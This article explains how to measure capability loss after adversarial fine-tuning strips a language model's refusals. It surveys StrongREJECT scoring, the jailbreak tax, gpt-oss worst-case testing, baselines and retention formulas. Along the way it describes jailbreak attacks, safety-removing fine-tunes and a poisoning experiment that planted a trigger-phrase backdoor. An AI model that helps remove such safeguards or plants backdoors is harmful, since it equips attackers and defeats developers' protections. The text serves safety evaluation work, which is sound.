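# Measuring how much capability a language model loses after adversarial fine-tuning

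## What capability regression is and why it is measured

Capability regression is a decline in what a language model can do after further training. It is a particular concern after adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests or becomes useful for harm. Some papers call this malicious or harmful fine-tuning. Such training often removes refusals, but it can also damage the model's knowledge, reasoning or ability to follow instructions. A badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker even if it never refuses. To measure the regression, an evaluator tests the model under the same conditions before and after fine-tuning and calculates how much of its original performance it has lost.

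### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model computes its answers using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by having it predict each next piece of a text and adjusting the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

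Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, or it can keep them fixed and train a small added set. The usual way to do the latter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a table of weights W, LoRA learns two smaller tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. This makes it practical to fine-tune large models on modest hardware, but training few weights does not guarantee that the model will lose little capability.

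Late in a model's development, the developer trains it to refuse certain requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a model it released for download in 2025. This refusal training mostly changes behaviour, and later training can undo it unintentionally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. Some refused less afterwards, and one complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In all 138, a simple classifier using the model's internal states could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with at least 97.7% accuracy. The models that refused less had therefore kept this information, but it no longer led them to refuse as often. A drop in refusals alone is weak evidence of what else in the model has changed.

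### Downloaded weights and fine-tuning services

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are publicly available to download. An attacker who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model at will and switch off any filter the developer shipped with it, and the developer has no reliable way to recall copies already in circulation. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

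The other route is a provider's fine-tuning service. The customer uploads training examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer sends requests to that copy without holding the weights. The provider can screen the training data, monitor how customers use the model and cut off access. These controls have not always been enough. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models through the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models went from refusing almost every harmful request to refusing very few.

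Attackers can fine-tune some models either by downloading the weights or by using a hosted service. When the AI company Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in July 2026, it put the full weights online and also offered the model on its own fine-tuning service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Microsoft lets customers fine-tune several open models on its platform, including a version of gpt-oss. OpenAI, by contrast, is winding down its fine-tuning service. It closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

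Evaluators have more control over the comparison between the original and fine-tuned models when they can download the weights, because downloaded weights don't change and anyone can rerun the original model years later. On a hosted service, the provider may retire the original, and OpenAI's fine-tuned models stop working when their base model is shut down.

### Benchmarks, accuracy and judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. When each task has a right answer, the usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from listed options and a program checks its choice against an answer key. This scoring is easy to run and leaves little room for dispute, but a model that guesses at random will still get about 25% of four-option questions right.

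One such test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To keep refusals out of the score, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) took as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability of starting its reply. This method records an answer even when the model would have refused.

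Requests for a plan, an explanation or a piece of code have no answer key, so researchers mostly score the responses with an automated judge. The judge is either a second language model that reads the request and the response and follows written scoring instructions, or a smaller model trained to imitate such scores. It can score thousands of responses in the time a human expert would need for a few. However, it can also make systematic errors, which in this field tend to make the attack look more effective than it is.

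### Compliance, capability and harm

Compliance is whether a model answers a harmful request, regardless of the answer's quality. Capability is how well the model performs a task when it attempts it. Harm here means real help to someone with bad intentions, and it requires both compliance and capability. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from measuring compliance and reporting it as harm.

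StrongREJECT, a benchmark that many later studies use as their harmfulness score, was an attempt to repair this. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 requests that the major providers forbid and paired them with an automated judge. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

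score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero. So does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both counts, since empty text is worth no more to an attacker than a refusal. A willing answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625.

To check the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate a total of 1,361 model responses. The crudest automated method, which searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success, overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.012.

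Phrase-matching is still used, though its results can differ sharply from those of other scoring methods. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. For one family of attacks, phrase-matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while an automated judge following the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. This disagreement alone doesn't establish which method is right, but the researchers also read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only restated the request in English. Language-model judges make errors too. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that they tend to overrate replies that promise a step-by-step guide but have no content.

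Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks themselves make a model's answers worse, even when the model is willing to answer. They tested this in two experiments where willingness was not a factor. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers. Later work named this effect the jailbreak tax. The experiments show that willingness can increase while ability falls, but they don't estimate how much capability is lost to fine-tuning, because jailbreak prompts leave the model's weights unchanged.

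Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's compliance rate on dangerous requests by its accuracy on WMDP. Suppose a model complies with 5% of dangerous requests and answers 70% of the test questions correctly, for a score of 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score rises to 0.665. If accuracy instead falls to 40%, the score is 0.38. Compliance is the same in the last two cases, but the model with lower accuracy is a good deal less useful. The product is a rough proxy, as the researchers acknowledge, because it assumes that the knowledge a model shows on harmless questions carries over to the harmful requests it agrees to answer.

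### The R1 case

Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran into the problem in February 2025 while testing a 70-billion-weight distillation of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a distillation is a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs. One of their fine-tuned versions looked like the best of their attacks. It scored over 93% for harmfulness on StrongREJECT and refused only 1.7% of requests.

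When the researchers read the model's outputs, they found that fine-tuning had completely removed its reasoning and made its answers much worse. They chose a lower-scoring version of the model as their main result and checked by hand that it typically gave detailed responses, some with reasoning.

StrongREJECT was built to catch empty answers, but its judge rates how specific and convincing a response is without an answer key, so a fluent, detailed answer can score well even if it is wrong. The score also doesn't compare the fine-tuned model with the original. The 313 requests are fairly simple, and a reasoning model that has lost its ability to reason may still write a passable paragraph for most of them. Murphy and colleagues described the damage from reading responses but gave no benchmark figure, so the size of the loss is unknown. Testing the model on hard problems with known answers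 before and after fine-tuning would have measured it.

A model can lose its refusals without losing much capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. OpenAI used its own training methods and a large budget, which most attackers lack. Fine-tuning can also reduce capability when the training content is not harmful. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared publicly shared fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen models with the originals and found most of them worse overall, with general capability down by about 9 points in both families. The capability loss from an attack therefore has to be measured each time, and some of it may be loss that ordinary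 fine-tuning would also cause.

### Who needs the measurement

Developers need to measure capability regression before they release a model's weights, because release is irreversible and the refusals may not last. They need to know how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker fine-tuned it. Suppose a developer removes the refusals clumsily and damages the model, which then does badly on questions about pathogens. The poor result may be due to the damage, in which case a more careful attacker would do better, and a developer who doesn't notice the regression will think the model is safer than it is.

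At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, then compared the fine-tuned model with other available models. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company made versions of Inkling that comply with harmful requests, and that these versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models offer. This is reassuring to the extent that the altered versions were still as capable as the original, but the post gives no figure for how much capability they lost.

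Providers of fine-tuning services must decide which models to offer, to whom, and with how much screening. Light screening may be enough if a customer can remove a model's refusals only by badly damaging its capabilities. But if the model keeps its capabilities, the provider is in effect renting out an unrestricted version of its product.

Outside evaluators have to judge such claims, and sometimes run the tests themselves. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, worked with OpenAI to test the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and FAR.AI tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge before its release. Evaluators have had little published work to compare against. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

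Researchers who build defences perhaps have the most direct interest in measuring capability regression, since some defences are meant to cause it. These defences prepare a model so that harmful fine-tuning destroys its general ability and leaves the attacker with a useless model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, some of this kind and some meant to keep the refusals in place, by attacking the protected models with LoRA and tracking harmfulness and capability throughout. Harmfulness ended higher than it began in all 72 runs, but the change in capability varied widely. In one run on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 on the StrongREJECT scale and then fell to 0.241, while average accuracy on four standard tests fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level expected from guessing on four-option questions. In a run on Llama-2, harmfulness rose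 from 0.013 to 0.393 and accuracy rose from 0.451 to 0.537. Both defences failed if judged by harmfulness alone, but the accuracy results show that the Qwen3 attacker was left with a model that can barely answer questions, while the Llama-2 attacker lost no capability that these tests can detect.

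## Choosing the baseline and the controls

The measured capability loss depends on which model the evaluator compares the fine-tuned model with. One option is the released model that the attacker started from, but its refusals can make it look less capable than it is. Developers therefore sometimes use a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. A benign fine-tuning control is the same starting model fine-tuned with the same settings on harmless data. Evaluators can also compare the fine-tuned model with a different model that the attacker could use instead.

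| Baseline | Question | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | How did the fine-tuning change the model that the attacker started from? | Refusals lower the baseline score and can hide a loss |
| Helpful-only version | How much of the model's ability, with refusals out of the way, does the attacker's version keep? | Removing the refusals may itself have damaged the model |
| Benign fine-tuning control | How much of the loss would fine-tuning on harmless data also cause? | Badly chosen harmless data can do more damage than the attack |
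| Another available model | Does the attacker gain anything by using the fine-tuned model? | The models often take the test under unequal conditions |

Suppose a released model scores 80% on a hard test and an adversarially fine-tuned copy scores 60%, a loss of 20 points. If a copy fine-tuned on harmless data scores 62%, nearly all of that loss comes from fine-tuning itself. If the developer's helpful-only version scores 78%, refusals can be removed with a loss of only 2 points, and a more careful attacker could probably get a score above 60%. If anyone can download a rival model that scores 65% and rarely refuses, the attacker has gained nothing on this test by fine-tuning. Only the comparison with the released model measures capability regression itself. The other comparisons help explain the loss or show whether it matters.

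### Refusals in the baseline score

The released model is a sound baseline only on questions it answers. Suppose it refuses 30% of a test's questions and gets 80% of the rest right, for a score of 56%. After adversarial fine-tuning, it answers every question and gets 60% right. Its score rises by 4 points, even though its accuracy on the questions it attempts falls by 20 points.

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues examined an extreme case. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned one version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models only to stop refusing. They trained a second version both to stop refusing and to specialise in biology, including practice with a web browser, and a third on computer security.

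The main biology results come from four tests. The released model seldom refused on three of them. On the fourth, Gryphon Free Response, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, it scored 0.0 because it refused. The biology version beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

That zero doesn't measure how much biology gpt-oss knew. Retention, the score after fine-tuning divided by the baseline score, can't be calculated from a baseline of zero. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. When they explain why the computer-security version improved so little, they add that most of the biology gain came from the anti-refusal training and the browser.

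The version that had only lost its refusals helps to separate these effects. If S is a model's score on a given test, then

S(biology) − S(released) = [S(anti-refusal) − S(released)] + [S(biology) − S(anti-refusal)]

The difference in the first bracket mostly reflects willingness, while the difference in the second reflects what the specialised training added, plus any effect of the browser if only the biology version had a browser. Running both versions with and without the browser would separate its effect from that of the training.

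This calculation works only if the anti-refusal training did little damage of its own. The evidence for that is OpenAI's statement that the model maintained its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA. GPQA is a suitable test because its science questions are harmless, so refusals don't lower the original model's score. But Wallace and colleagues give no scores, and "maintained" could include a drop of a point or two. The statement also doesn't cover the biology version, which was trained on data that included the biology questions from GPQA and the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. A high score by that version on either benchmark could therefore reflect practice on the test itself.

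A helpful-only version isn't always necessary. On the computer-security tests, the original gpt-oss never refused, and OpenAI's o3, the main comparison model, refused only 0.7% of the time. Wallace and colleagues therefore used the ordinary o3 for those tests and a helpful-only o3 for biology. It makes sense to measure the baseline's refusal rate on each test first and look for a substitute only where refusals are common.

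OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. Among other things, this improved the reporting of refusals. METR (2025) reviewed only how OpenAI tested whether adversarial fine-tuning could make the model dangerous, not the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it.

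Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's helpful-only model. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that such models matter for testing dangerous capabilities because safety-trained models often refuse the questions. An evaluator who downloads the weights can make a helpful-only version, but any damage from removing the refusals then becomes part of the baseline, which is the same problem OpenAI has.

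### Teaching a model to refuse harmless questions

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting with a model that did not refuse the test questions, which were harmless and had known answers. They recorded its accuracy as the baseline, then made it refuse the questions, used an attack to undo the refusals, and scored its answers again. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of baseline accuracy lost, measured only on the questions the attacked model answers.

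The questions came from WMDP's biology section and from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The researchers made the model refuse these questions either by giving it a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic or by fine-tuning it. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems with the instruction and 95.5% after the fine-tuning. The researchers then tried eight attacks, including fine-tuning the model again on ordinary questions and correct answers.

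The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy on WMDP and GSM8K. So did filling the prompt with many examples of a model answering forbidden questions, although on WMDP that attack got the model to answer less than 20% of the time. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, caused the largest loss, up to 91% of the original accuracy on GSM8K. That is enough to take Llama 3.1 70B from 93.9% to about 8%. On the hardest MATH problems, PAIR reduced accuracy by more than 80%, while translating the request into other languages and TAP, a more elaborate version of PAIR, each reduced it by more than 40%.

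An attack's success at overcoming refusals poorly predicted how much accuracy the model lost. On WMDP, PAIR and fine-tuning overcame refusals at similar rates but had very different effects on accuracy. For most attacks, the tax on Llama 3.1 405B was about as high as on the smaller versions.

The fine-tuning result is the most relevant one for capability regression, but it is easy to read too much into it. The attack trained the model on correct answers to the same kind of question as the test, which is close to ideal material for restoring accuracy. A real attacker's data consists of compliant answers to harmful requests and may contain no mathematics. The refusals were also recent and confined to one topic. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can undo refusals without much loss of capability, but it does not show how much a typical adversarial fine-tune reduces capability.

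Nikolić and colleagues tested a developer's own refusals by rewording GSM8K problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, leaving the arithmetic unchanged. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. The PAIR and TAP attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. The strange wording might have confused the model even without an attack, so the researchers wrote another set of problems about unicorns and magic potions and used Claude's score on those as the baseline. They did not fine-tune Claude, so the study has no case in which fine-tuning removes a developer's own refusals.

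Teaching a model to refuse could also have damaged it before any attack. The researchers checked this by testing the models on subjects they had not been trained to refuse. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 83.6% on social science and humanities questions before fine-tuning to refuse mathematics and 84.6% after. When it was instead fine-tuned to refuse biology, its score on the easiest MATH problems fell from 88.5% to 87.0%. Neither change is big enough to explain the larger capability losses measured after the attacks.

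The attacked model's accuracy covers only the questions it answered, while the original model's covers all of them. If the attacked model answers only a fifth of the questions, and those are the easy ones, the measured capability loss will be too small. An evaluator can fix this by scoring the original model on those same questions.

### What fine-tuning alone costs

A fine-tuned model may score lower than the released model because its training data was harmful, because the dataset was narrow, or because the training settings changed the weights too much. A benign fine-tuning control helps to distinguish these causes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports a case in which this control reverses the obvious interpretation of the results.

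Poisoning means slipping harmful examples into data that someone else will use to train a model. In one of the study's experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, to make it refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger phrase. It then complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and none that lacked it. The researchers fine-tuned another copy on 1,000 examples with no poison. They then gave both copies and the original model 100 questions from each of three tests: ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which cover school science, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

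| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| PIQA | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

On ARC Challenge the poisoned model scored 0.54 and the original 0.84, so the poisoned model kept 64% of the original's score and lost 36%. The unpoisoned model, in the middle column, lost 51%, and it did worse than the poisoned model on all three tests. These figures therefore give no evidence that the harmful examples caused any of the damage. Without the middle column, most readers would attribute the loss to the harmful examples.

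The study's conclusion that poisoning preserves ordinary capabilities is based on a comparison with the unpoisoned fine-tune. That is the right baseline for a poisoner, who wants the victim to notice nothing odd about the finished model. To judge how useful the finished model is, however, it should be compared with the original model. An attacker who ends up with the finished model has lost about a third of the original's score on ARC Challenge, regardless of the cause.

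The researchers attribute part of the drop to answer format, because their training data had no multiple-choice questions and the fine-tuned models had trouble replying with just a letter. They also suspect that better harmless data would have prevented the loss. If so, the control measures the loss caused by this particular dataset, not by fine-tuning in general. There was only one model of each kind. With 100 questions, the 13-point gap on ARC Challenge could just about be due to chance, but the gap on ARC Easy is too wide for that.

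The control doesn't match the poisoned model perfectly either. The study included one refusal for every poisoned example, so the poisoned dataset had 800 ordinary instructions, 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers. Under that rule, a dataset without poison would have no refusals, only ordinary instructions. The researchers suggest that more varied training data may have helped the poisoned model keep more of its ability. A closer control would keep the other 900 examples and replace only the harmful answers with harmless ones of similar length and style.

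Refusals can't explain the losses, because none of the three models refused any of the ARC or PIQA questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the original model refused 6%, the model fine-tuned without poison refused 29%, and the one fine-tuned with poison refused 39%. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model refuse more requests of some kinds while complying with more of others, so an evaluator needs refusal rates for every model in the comparison, not only the baseline.

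### Other models as the baseline

Developers deciding whether to release weights care most about what the release would add to the models attackers already have. Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version of gpt-oss with the helpful-only o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of the four main biology tests and below it on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but its lead over them on Gryphon Free Response was within the margin of error.

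According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss had a browser in the Gryphon test and the three rival open models did not. Nobody had fine-tuned the rivals to stop refusing, so OpenAI used jailbreak prompts, which may have lowered their scores, given what Nikolić and colleagues found. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the rivals' worst-case capabilities, and expect most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss. This bias makes their conclusion safer, because a rival that keeps up despite these disadvantages is probably as capable as gpt-oss. The same bias would seriously weaken a claim that gpt-oss was well ahead.

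In another comparison, OpenAI gave both models the same anti-refusal training before testing them. Its researchers wanted to know whether cutting back the biology in gpt-oss's pretraining data had weakened its biology knowledge, so they compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without that cut. The two models performed about the same, which suggests that the cut had little effect. Giving every model the same training takes a lot of work when there are many competing models, and OpenAI did not have the capacity to fine-tune all of them.

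Thinking Machines, which credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing, also used existing open models as the baseline when it tested Inkling without refusals. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it did the same for a smaller model released two weeks later and reached the same conclusion. In its post on open weights, Thinking Machines says that matching existing models is not enough to justify release, and that it also considered whether features such as image and audio input would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

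Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives a score of 87.2% for the released model on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but neither card gives a score for the altered versions. Testing the altered versions on the same questions would have shown whether removing the refusals had damaged the model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release, and cites comparison with open and closed models as a way to estimate the added risk. A baseline of other models goes out of date quickly, unlike a comparison with the model's own original version. The larger gpt-oss model scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond at its highest reasoning setting in August 2025, and less than a year later the five rival open models on the Inkling card scored between 86.7% and 91.1%.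 A model that adds nothing to what is available today might have added a great deal a year ago. Wallace and colleagues warn that each release in a series could look harmless by comparison while the series as a whole reaches a dangerous level.

### Conditions that must stay the same

A before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning only if nothing else changes between the runs. The evaluator has to use the same prompts, number of worked examples in each prompt, reasoning budget, tools, sampling settings and grader for both models. A change in any of these can produce an apparent loss or hide a real one.

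A difference in reasoning budget can change a model's score more than the attack does. gpt-oss has three reasoning levels, which roughly set how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI reports that the larger model, without tools, scores 67.1% on GPQA Diamond at the low level, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high. An evaluator who ran the original at high and a fine-tuned copy at low would find a relative drop of 16% even if the weights were identical. A line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) sets the level, so someone who replaces that prompt may change the level without noticing. A fine-tuned model may also write less at the same level. That is a real effect of the training, so the evaluator should record the length of the answers but not adjust the level to compensate.

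The original and fine-tuned models also need the same prompt format and the same worked examples. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a custom format for marking who is speaking, and warns that the model needs it to perform at its best. If the test software applies this format to the original but omits it for the fine-tuned copy, it will produce a loss that the change in weights didn't cause. Worked examples show the model how to answer. A fine-tuned model that has stopped replying with a letter may do so again after seeing five examples, so scores from runs with and without examples aren't directly comparable.

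The effect of tools depends on the test. At the low reasoning level, tools raise the larger gpt-oss model's score from 50.4% to 72.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but only from 67.1% to 68.1% on GPQA Diamond. When the tool is a web browser, both models also need the same list of blocked sites, or one may find the answers online.

An evaluation should use the same sampling settings and the same number of attempts per question for the original model and its fine-tuned copy. Sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next words. The best known is temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and higher values add randomness. A comparison between two companies' models can reasonably use different settings for each, because developers recommend different settings for different models.

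When answers need judgement, scores depend on the grader as well as the model being tested. OpenAI used a language model to grade answers to its long biology questions, then adjusted both the grader and the scoring instructions after feedback from a biosecurity expert. Such changes improve a test, but scores from before and after them cannot be compared. Evaluators can keep scores comparable by saving every response and regrading them all with the final grader and instructions.

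The baseline must also be the exact model that was fine-tuned. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss and caution that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which describes the released version. Inkling's weights come in two numerical formats, one compressed to use less memory, and an evaluator should run the original and the fine-tuned copy in the same format.

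For the same reason, a published score is a poor substitute for a fresh run. In another experiment, Souly, Rando and colleagues poisoned Pythia, an open research model, and retested the original model for comparison. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the original's published score was 0.215, its retest score was 0.230, and the poisoned model scored 0.220. Poisoning therefore appears to raise the score by 0.005 against the published baseline but lower it by 0.010 against the retest, though both differences are tiny.

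## Computing the loss

Once an evaluator has scored the original model and the fine-tuned copy under the same conditions, they can compute the loss from the two scores in several ways. In the formulas below, scores run from 0 to 1, and "chance" is the expected score from random guessing.

- drop in points = 100 × (before − after)
- retention = after / before
- relative drop = 1 − retention = (before − after) / before
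- error ratio = (1 − after) / (1 − before)
- above-chance retention = (after − chance) / (before − chance)

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B falls from 53.7% to 43.2% on ARC Challenge, where most questions have four options. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B without limiting the damage cut its score from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. The last row of the table shows an invented model on an easy four-option test.

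| Case | Before | After | Chance | Drop in points | Retention | Above-chance retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC Challenge | 53.7% | 43.2% | 25% | 10.5 | 80% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 59% | 18% | 10% | 41 | 31% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Invented model, easy test | 98% | 95% | 25% | 3 | 97% | 96% | 2.5 |

Qwen3-8B did worst by a wide margin on every measure except error ratio. The invented model did worst on that one, although it still gets 95% of the questions right.

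### Points and percentages

A drop in points is the simplest measure and needs no assumptions, but it doesn't account for the starting score. A 10-point drop is half the score of a model that started at 20% and a ninth of the score of one that started at 90%. Retention and relative drop express the loss in proportion to the baseline. Reports often leave unclear whether a figure is absolute or relative. "Accuracy fell by 20%" could mean that Llama-3.1-8B went from 53.7% to 43.0% or to 33.7%. Writing "points" for differences between percentages, and always giving the scores before and after fine-tuning, removes the ambiguity.

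The jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured is a relative drop in accuracy that doesn't correct for guessing, so taxes on different kinds of test aren't comparable. Llama 3.1 70B initially scored 79.2% on the WMDP biology questions, which have four options, and 93.9% on GSM8K, which requires a numerical answer. If an attack erased everything the model knew and it could only guess, it would score about 25% on WMDP, a tax of 68%, and close to 0% on GSM8K, a tax of nearly 100%. A 60% tax on WMDP is therefore close to a total loss, while a model with the same tax on GSM8K still solves 38% of the problems.

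### Correcting for guesses

The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance

and so

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training data, rescales its scores this way because its tests have different numbers of options. Dividing k after fine-tuning by k before fine-tuning cancels the (1 − chance) terms and gives above-chance retention. On this assumption, Llama-3.1-8B could answer 38% of ARC Challenge questions without guessing before fine-tuning and 24% afterwards, a retention of 63%.

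School and university exams have long made the same correction by deducting marks for wrong answers. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning, gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(options − 1) for a wrong one. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so Llama-3.1-8B's baseline is 0.537 − 0.463/3, or 0.383 points per question, the same 38%.

Correcting for chance can change a result considerably. In the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, plain retention on ARC Challenge was 64% for the poisoned model and 49% for the one fine-tuned without poison. Counting only accuracy above chance, retention was 49% and 27%. The poisoned model still retained more, but both models lost at least half of their above-chance accuracy.

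MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so the true chance level is a little above 10%. If it were 12%, Qwen3-8B's above-chance retention would be 13% instead of 16%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, corrects for chance on each question separately. It subtracts a ninth of a point for a wrong answer when there are ten options and a third of a point when there are four, then averages the scores over all questions.

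A badly damaged model may also give the same letter every time instead of guessing at random. If C is the right answer to 30% of the questions, a model that always picks C will score 30%, and correcting for a chance score of 25% will make it look as if it knows some of the answers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) avoids this by setting chance at the score of the best constant answer, which would be 30% here. For tasks whose answer is a whole sequence, it sets chance at zero. The same makes sense for tests like GSM8K, where guesses are almost never right. With chance at zero, above-chance retention equals ordinary retention.

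Above-chance retention is unstable when the original model's score is close to chance. A model that goes from 27% to 26% on a four-option test keeps 96% of its score but only 50% of its above-chance score, and on most tests a one-point difference could easily be luck. Using a test on which the original model does clearly better than guessing avoids this problem. Above-chance retention can also be negative. Hossain and colleagues found that two defences left Llama 3 8B models at around 8% on MMLU-Pro, below the 10% expected from guessing, partly because the models copied answers from the worked examples. A negative value usually means that the model is failing to answer the question, which the know-or-guess assumption doesn't allow for.

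### Error ratios near the top of the scale

A model whose accuracy falls from 98% to 95% retains 97% of its original score, but its error rate rises from 2% to 5%. The difference matters most when a task depends on many correct answers in a row. If a task takes 20 steps, the model's accuracy on each step equals its test accuracy, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls from 67% to 36%. Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions, and a model may correct some of its errors, but a small loss on an easy test can become a large one in use.

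The error ratio is much less useful when the starting score is low. A model that falls from 30% to 15% has lost half its score, but its errors rise only from 70% to 85%, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio also has an upper limit. Qwen3-8B got 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong before fine-tuning, and random guessing would get about 90% wrong, so reducing the model to guessing would give a ratio of 2.2. The actual ratio was 2.0, which is close to that limit even though it may look moderate.

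When accuracy is near 100%, a few questions can change the error ratio substantially. On a 100-question test, a fall from 98% to 95% means that errors rise from two to five, a ratio of 2.5. If the answer key has one mistake, the original model may have made only one error and the fine-tuned model four, which would make the ratio 4. The error ratio is probably worth reporting only when the baseline is above about 90% and the test has many hundreds of questions.

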